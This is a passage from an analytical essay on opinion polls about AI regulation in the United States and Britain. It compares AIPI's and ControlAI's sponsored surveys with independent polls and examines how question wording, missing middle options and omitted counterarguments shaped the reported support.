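A poll from the California Chamber of Commerce, a business group that opposed the bill, found 46% opposed. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called the poll's wording "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen", according to The American Prospect. (A push poll is designed to change opinions rather than measure them.) The magazine contrasted it with three polls from AIPI, which it described as "pro-regulation". Those polls showed support of 59%, 65% and then 70%.

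AIPI responded to critics, whom it did not name, with a new poll on SB1047 that Colson wrote with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. Their question mentioned audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general, as well as opponents' fear that the bill would concentrate power in the industry. The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

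This is good evidence against the charge that AIPI's wording had created the majority. The wording may still have had some effect, because support was eight points below the 70% in AIPI's previous poll. Supporters' arguments also came last, just before voters chose, which may have raised support.

Support's lead fell from 37 points to 15 when Colson and Ball told the same voters which public figures and groups were on each side. Of those voters, 48% sided with supporters and 33% with opponents, even though the supporters' list included Elon Musk and two of the best-known AI researchers.

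Some questions posed a choice that most people would find easy. In a 2024 AIPI poll reported by TIME, three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving "as fast as possible". The careful approach meant keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so voters who wanted both speed and that protection had no option to choose. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, similarly criticized another pollster, Blue Rose Research, for "leading questions and false choices".

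In 2026 AIPI defended its polling by asking about the same thing in several ways. In *The AI Safety Majority*, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. AIPI presents this as proof that wording doesn't matter much. The results do show that the majority is robust, but a pollster could change its size by up to 19 points through the choice of question. The 78% came from offering "no regulation" as the alternative, which only 8% chose. When the alternative was voluntary review of the most capable models, which is more realistic, 65% preferred required review and 22% preferred voluntary review.

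The report calls partisan differences "negligible", and Democrats and Republicans were within six points on its main safety questions. But the AI Policy Institute reports that 88% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats support the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge signed by President Trump and six AI companies. The agreement between the parties may depend partly on voters not being told which politicians are behind a proposal.

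### The same subjects without an advocacy client

If AIPI's sponsorship inflated its results, other pollsters should have found less support for caution, and on some subjects they did. YouGov's own June 2023 poll used the same statement as AIPI's July poll, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Monmouth University asked by telephone about a federal agency in January 2023, and the polling company Ipsos asked about licences for AI developers that April. AI Impacts lists all three results. Pew Research Center (2025) has tracked concern and excitement about AI since 2021. YouGov (2026) asked about state laws, and YouGov also asked about data centres for *The Economist* that year.

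| Subject | AIPI | Poll without an advocacy client |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk should be a global priority | 70% agree, 11% disagree | YouGov: 55% agree, 18% disagree |
| Licences for AI developers | 64% for, 13% against | Ipsos: 74% for, 12% against |
| A federal agency for AI | 56% for, 14% against | Monmouth: 55% for, 41% against |
| Feelings about AI, summer 2023 | 62% concerned, 21% excited | Pew: 52% concerned, 10% excited |
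| Local data centres, 2026 | 57% would ban, 21% would allow | *Economist*/YouGov: 60% oppose, 24% support |
| Barring states from regulating AI, 2026 | 16% for | YouGov: 31% for, 40% against |

The question on extinction as a priority gives the clearest comparison, because YouGov ran both polls less than two months apart and used the same sentence. AIPI's figure was 15 points higher, far more than chance would explain. AIPI's poll surveyed voters and YouGov's own poll surveyed all adult citizens, but that difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap. If AI Impacts lists AIPI's questions in the order YouGov asked them, respondents reached the sentence after many questions about AI's dangers, and those earlier questions would be the obvious explanation.

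Ipsos, however, found ten points more support for licences than AIPI did. AIPI's proposal also included safety evaluations and independent audits, and voters read arguments first, which may have put some of them off. AIPI and Monmouth found almost equal support for a federal agency but very different levels of opposition. AIPI's 30% "unsure" probably included many people who would have said no if an interviewer had pressed them. That matters because AIPI advertised a lead of "more than 3:1", while Monmouth's was about four to three.

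Pew surveyed a probability panel within three weeks of AIPI's poll, which makes its result a useful comparison. Concern was ten points lower in Pew's poll, but excitement was lower too, because 36% of Pew's respondents chose "equally concerned and excited" and only 16% of AIPI's chose "totally neutral". Concerned respondents outnumbered excited ones by five to one in Pew's poll and three to one in AIPI's, so YouGov's opt-in panel had not produced an unusually fearful sample.

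The data-centre figures match well too. But AIPI got its 57% by asking people to choose between a ban and data centres with no AI-specific rules. When the alternative was data centres with safety rules and job protections, support for a ban fell to 38%.

AIPI's figure differs from YouGov's by a factor of two only on state laws. YouGov asked whether people supported the federal government blocking states from passing their own AI laws, and 30% were not sure. AIPI offered a compromise, letting states act until Congress passes federal rules, which 50% chose. Another 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely. AIPI adds these together to report that 70% want states to keep some authority. The same answers equally support saying that two thirds, the 50% plus another 16%, would accept federal rules replacing state ones once Congress acts.

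Other pollsters also find, as AIPI does, that most Americans want AI regulated. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 48% wanted AI "much more regulated" and 27% "somewhat more", while 9% wanted no change and 4% wanted less. The combined 75% was close to the 78% YouGov found in August 2023. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 77% of registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. Gallup, which recruits its panel at random, found that 80% of adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9% preferred speed. Gallup did not ask which rules they wanted. People can want regulation without trusting the government to carry it out. In an Ipsos poll from June 2023, 83% did not trust AI companies to develop the technology responsibly, and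 72% did not trust the federal government to regulate it.

### Too fast, or fast enough

Polls on the pace of AI disagree mainly because some let people say the present pace is fine. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a Harris poll that offered only two choices, developing AI slowly to "get it right the first time" or quickly with mistakes along the way. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) describes a similar choice for Fox News. But Public First offered a middle option in March 2023, as did the survey reported in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* later that year. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024) used a seven-point scale.

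| Poll | Slower, or too fast | Middle option | Faster, or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI/YouGov, July 2023 | 72% | not offered | 12% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | 77% | not offered | 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | about 80% | not offered | about 20% |
| Public First, March 2023 | 33% | 39% | 11% |
| AIMS, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% |
| Verasight, January 2024 | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| *Economist*/YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% |

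Until early 2024, no poll in the table that offered a middle option found a majority for slowing down. AIPI's 72% therefore included many people who would have chosen the current speed if AIPI had offered that option.

In the 2026 *Economist* poll, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, including 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans, even though "about the right pace" was also an option. Three weeks earlier, 71% had said so in answer to what YouGov calls a "similar question", so the six-point drop may come from the wording. The rise from 49% in 2023 is harder to attribute to wording alone. Different pollsters asked different questions, but the gap is wide, and AI had advanced a great deal in between.

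People who think AI is moving too fast do not necessarily want to stop it. In 2023, Public First found that 24% thought banning new AI research was a good idea and 48% thought it was a bad one. In AIPI's June 2026 survey, 66% preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's, and 21% preferred the ban.

The wish for a slower pace also does not depend on fear of extinction. The *Economist* poll asked respondents about a claim by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, without naming him, that if anybody builds superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks), everyone on Earth will die. Only 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. So at least 43% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly but did not accept that claim. YouGov's respondents had many other possible reasons for wanting a slower pace. For example, 41% expected AI to do the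 economy more harm than good.

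## British polls on AI risk and superintelligence, including ControlAI's

YouGov asked Britons about AI and human extinction as early as 2016, long before the pause letter. It showed them a list of threats and asked them to choose up to three as "the most likely to cause human extinction", rather than asking how concerned they were. The list in YouGov (2022) included robots and AI alongside nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic, an asteroid, the bees dying out and a religious apocalypse.

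In 2016, 5% chose robots or AI, and in February 2022, 7% did. By June 2023 the figure had reached 17%, according to YouGov (2023). Field's entry in a catalogue of British surveys, *Likelihood of various human extinction events*, records that YouGov questioned 2,076 adults on 31 May and 1 June. The interviews began the day after the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

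A ten-point rise in a sample of that size is well beyond chance, but some of it may have been a reaction to the news. The ranking had shifted with the news before. In January 2022, 43% of Britons chose nuclear war, and YouGov found that 61% did after Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later. The news about AI in 2023 also seems to have changed people's views of what might cause human extinction more than their views of how likely it was, since the share who thought an extinction event likely in their lifetime stayed at around one in ten.

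In the same poll, 64% said the government should be making contingency plans for robots and AI, up from 27% in 2016. That put AI level with volcanic eruptions and tsunamis (64%) and just above meteorites (62%), but far below nuclear threats (88%) and pandemics (87%). In a separate YouGov study, 68% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

That November, the government hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and newspapers were again full of warnings about human extinction. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that week that 18% of Britons thought first of the risk to humanity's survival when AI came up, up from 17% earlier in the year, while 50% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs and society, down from 52%. Months of coverage had barely changed what people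 thought of first, although someone who thinks first of jobs may still worry about extinction.

### ControlAI's poll of January 2025

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI systems, paid YouGov to survey 2,344 British adults online on 16–17 January 2025. YouGov's polls for the AI Policy Institute in the United States were also sponsored. The results below come from ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) and the first press report on the poll, Perrigo's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (2025), published by TIME.

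| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| Developers must prove that AI systems are safe before release | 87% |
| The AI Safety Institute must test advanced models | 82% |
| Companies are legally accountable for harm from AI | 82% |
| Monitoring of large computing clusters | 76% |
| A ban on AI that can escape its environment | 75% |
| Making the AI Safety Institute a regulator | 74% |
| Preventing the quick development of superintelligence | 73% |
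| Licences for AI developers | 71% |
| A ban on AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful | 63% |
| A ban on smarter-than-human AI | 60% |

The AI Safety Institute is a government body that tests companies' models before release but cannot require changes. Perrigo also reports that 9% of respondents trusted the chief executives of technology companies to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation.

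ControlAI's summary paraphrases the questions and gives only the shares in favour. This matters most for the lower figures. The 60% support for a ban on smarter-than-human AI would show a public heavily on one side if 10% opposed it, but a divided one if 40% did. The 9% figure on technology executives has the same problem, since the other 91% may include many people who had no opinion of them.

Perrigo and ControlAI describe even the top result differently. Perrigo reports it as backing for a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe, and ControlAI as backing for "a safety regime for AI development", which is much vaguer and would be easier to support.

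Several of the proposals contain terms that few people use. A respondent would need to know what a large computing cluster is for, or what it would mean for an AI system to escape its environment. "Smarter than human" may be the least clear term, even though the words are ordinary. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, and a few Americans had told YouGov that AI was already more intelligent than people. Someone with that view would think the ban covered products already on sale, whereas ControlAI means future systems.

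ControlAI and Perrigo describe the proposals without mentioning any drawbacks or opposing arguments. A licensing scheme might delay useful products or favour large companies that can afford lawyers, and a British ban might move the work abroad. ControlAI also says that respondents "consistently and decisively preferred" a government-supervised framework "designed to prevent potential dangers" over "the current unregulated approach". If YouGov's questions used similar wording, they favoured the framework, because few people would choose a lack of regulation over preventing danger.

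In 2025, YouGov asked people in seven EU countries whether effective regulation or encouraging AI development should be the greater priority for governments. Between 55% and 73% in each country chose regulation. Britons might have answered differently, but those figures suggest that a majority can still favour regulation when a question states a trade-off, though probably not as many as 87%.

### Why support falls from 87% to 60%

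At least 27% of respondents must have supported requiring proof of safety without supporting a ban on smarter-than-human AI. The simplest explanation is that a safety requirement doesn't seem to involve any sacrifice. People already expect proof of safety for medicines and cars, and requiring it for AI lets them keep whatever benefits AI may bring. A ban would mean permanently giving up those benefits, including the cures for diseases that some people think a very intelligent machine might find.

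The results for the three bans fit this explanation. Support was 75% for banning AI that can escape, which sounds like a failure of control. It was 63% for banning AI that can improve itself and 60% for banning AI that is smarter than people, which many would consider a useful quality in a machine. The word "quick" probably matters too. Superintelligence is smarter than people by definition, yet 73% wanted to prevent its quick development and only 60% wanted to ban smarter-than-human AI. At least 13% therefore seem to have objected to the speed of development rather than to superintelligence itself.

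Respondents to ControlAI's poll could support every proposal on the list, so the poll can't show which they would have preferred. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, Americans who had to choose preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by about three to one. If Britons are at all similar, many of the 60% would have settled for safety rules.

The more popular proposal might, however, be the stricter one in practice. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's executive director, told Perrigo that nobody should pursue superintelligent systems "until we know how to prove that they're safe". If developers do not yet know how to prove this, a law demanding proof would stop them from releasing such systems. It could also keep less powerful models off the market, depending on how much proof it required. Few of the 87% are likely to have had this in mind, and support would probably have been lower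 if the question had spelled it out.

### How ControlAI used the results

Perrigo's article appeared on 6 February 2025, a few days before political leaders and technology executives met in Paris for an AI summit. Perrigo presented the poll as evidence of a growing gap between the public and the government. The Labour Party had promised new AI rules before the 2024 election but repeatedly delayed its AI bill once in office. In January, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that AI would be "mainlined into the veins" of the nation to boost growth. Miotti accused the government of "sidelining their promises" and said the public wanted it to keep those promises.

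The poll is decent evidence for part of that claim. Labour pledged to put the AI Safety Institute into law with the powers of a regulator, and 74% of respondents supported this. But respondents did not have to weigh it against economic growth, which was the government's reason for hesitating.

ControlAI released the figures with a statement from 16 British lawmakers from both major parties, who asked for binding rules on the most powerful systems only. They said specialised AI boosts growth, science and medicine, whereas superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". ControlAI likewise described the results on its website as a "public mandate" for "surgical, targeted" regulation. However, support for a licensing scheme or a safety test does not show that respondents wanted to regulate only the most powerful systems, and some may have wanted rules for all AI.

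The technology site BGR published a reply the same day, Chris Smith's column *Brits want to ban ‘smarter-than-human’ AI* (2025). Smith accepted the demand for proof of safety and the ban on systems that can escape, but called a ban on smarter-than-human AI futile. He argued that other countries would carry on developing it, and that even an international agreement would not stop secret government projects or small developers. He also doubted that AI would deliver the scientific breakthroughs the lawmakers wanted without first matching and then exceeding human intelligence.

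Smith objected to the policy but did not dispute that 60% of Britons supported it. His objection does point to an important detail that the reported question leaves out, which is whether other countries would join the ban. People who support a worldwide ban may well oppose one that applies only to Britain. In Perrigo's article, Miotti responded to the economic worry by saying that narrow rules would spare most of the industry, unlike the EU's broad AI Act. That response does not address the possibility that developers elsewhere would build superintelligence anyway.

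### When people have to rank the threats

Three days after YouGov finished ControlAI's poll, it asked 2,225 British adults its own question about the causes of extinction, on 20–21 January according to Field. About two thirds placed nuclear war among their top three. Groups campaigning about other dangers evidently overstate YouGov's results too. In *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, written for the London branch of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, Shawcroft reported that two thirds of Britons considered nuclear war the likeliest cause.

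In a YouGov study of several Western countries, 9% to 16% of people, depending on the country, put robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war. The share choosing AI may be lower when people have to name causes themselves. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked Britons to name three without showing them a list, and 9% mentioned AI.

Britons sound far more worried on other questions. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. Much of the difference comes from the wording, because a "threat to humanity" need not mean extinction. But Americans showed a similar gap in the summer of 2025 even though both questions were about extinction, with 43% on the concern scale against 16% in the ranking.

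Both results can be right. Suppose someone thinks the chance of extinction is 5% from nuclear war, 3% from climate change, 2% from a pandemic and 1% from AI. A 1% chance that AI will kill everyone is a good reason to be very concerned, but this person would leave AI out of the top three. People can say they are very concerned about any number of threats, but where they rank AI depends on what else is on the list.

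Competition from other threats is only part of the explanation. In the January 2022 poll, the shares for the eight most popular causes shown in YouGov's table add up to 191%, or about two choices per person. Many people must therefore have had an unused choice that they could have given to AI. When nuclear war gained 18 points after the invasion of Ukraine, the other causes hardly changed, so people seem to have added it without dropping other answers. So most Britons probably did not see AI as a likely cause of extinction, even if it worried them.

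The ranking would also be a poor measure of how many people fear extinction, because someone who thinks humans will never die out can still name the most likely cause. In early 2022, 23% of Britons told YouGov that humans will never die out. People may also want the government to plan for threats that rank low. Only 16% thought the loss of bees was a likely cause of extinction, but 72% wanted the government to plan for it.

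### British questions in 2026

On 19 February 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 4,668 British adults which of several views on the development of AI came closest to their own. One view got 79%, another 8%, and the other 13% were probably unsure. The published percentages do not come with the text of the answers. The 79% may have been for putting regulation before development, as in YouGov's European survey, but that is a guess, so the figure is not good evidence of support for any particular policy.

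YouGov asked about extinction again on 10 September, during the run of warnings from the AI industry. YouGov (2026) asked whether AI "ending all human life is a realistic or unrealistic prospect". This wording improves on the earlier questions in some ways, because it excludes lesser disasters, asks what people believe instead of how they feel, and doesn't make them weigh AI against nuclear war. But it sets no time limit, and "realistic" could mean anything from a 1% chance to a probable outcome. The share who chose "realistic" can't be compared directly with the 17% from 2023 or with the American figures for concern.

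YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, an article on the warnings, described a general rise in concern that month. The "impact of AI" covers much besides extinction, and Britons' everyday worries may be about more immediate matters. In October, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* identified privacy and trust as particular concerns and reported that half of Britons still used AI every week. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported that three in five Britons "aren't fans of AI giants", which fits the low trust in technology executives that ControlAI had found.

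### What surveys with random samples asked

All of YouGov's British polls use its opt-in panel. Researchers could check the results by putting the same questions to a probability panel, such as the one run by the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen). NatCen recruits its panel from people it first selected at random for surveys such as British Social Attitudes. It also interviews some members by telephone, which brings in people who rarely go online. NatCen used this panel for a study of AI between 25 October and 24 November 2024, finishing less than two months before ControlAI's poll.

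The two surveys had little in common. NatCen asked about AI in decisions such as those in courts and the welfare system. Many respondents wanted humans to remain accountable alongside the machines, and 31% preferred humans to make and explain the decisions. These results are compatible with ControlAI's finding that 82% wanted companies to be accountable for harm, but they do not cover superintelligence.

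Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) also drew on NatCen's panel and included extra people with low incomes or few digital skills, whom online polls can easily miss. It asked about eight uses of AI, including facial recognition, driverless cars and assessing cancer risk. NatCen's *Political attitudes shape public perceptions of artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people's political values strongly influenced their views, especially on the government's use of AI for surveillance and welfare decisions, so national averages can hide political disagreement.

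The random samples neither confirm nor contradict the finding that 60% supported a ban. The questions in ControlAI's poll left out drawbacks and counterarguments, which is probably a bigger weakness than its sampling. An unrepresentative panel might move a result by several points, but it is unlikely to have created a majority of 87%.

Sponsors who want more AI also choose their own poll questions. In mid-2025, Ipsos surveyed 3,727 British adults for the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that favours faster AI adoption. The institute said it wanted to find out how the government could "improve public attitudes towards AI" so that people would adopt it sooner. Unlike ControlAI, which had treated public worry as a mandate for government action, the institute treated it as an obstacle to adoption.

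Survey figures give some idea of how much AI matters to Britons compared with other issues. In June 2026, ONS (2026), the national statistics office, found that people most often cited the cost of living (88%), the health service (78%) and the economy (70%) as issues facing the country. Asked about the negative effects of AI, 81% mentioned difficulty telling whether news or information is fake, 77% the use of personal data without consent and 63% a greater chance of cybercrime.
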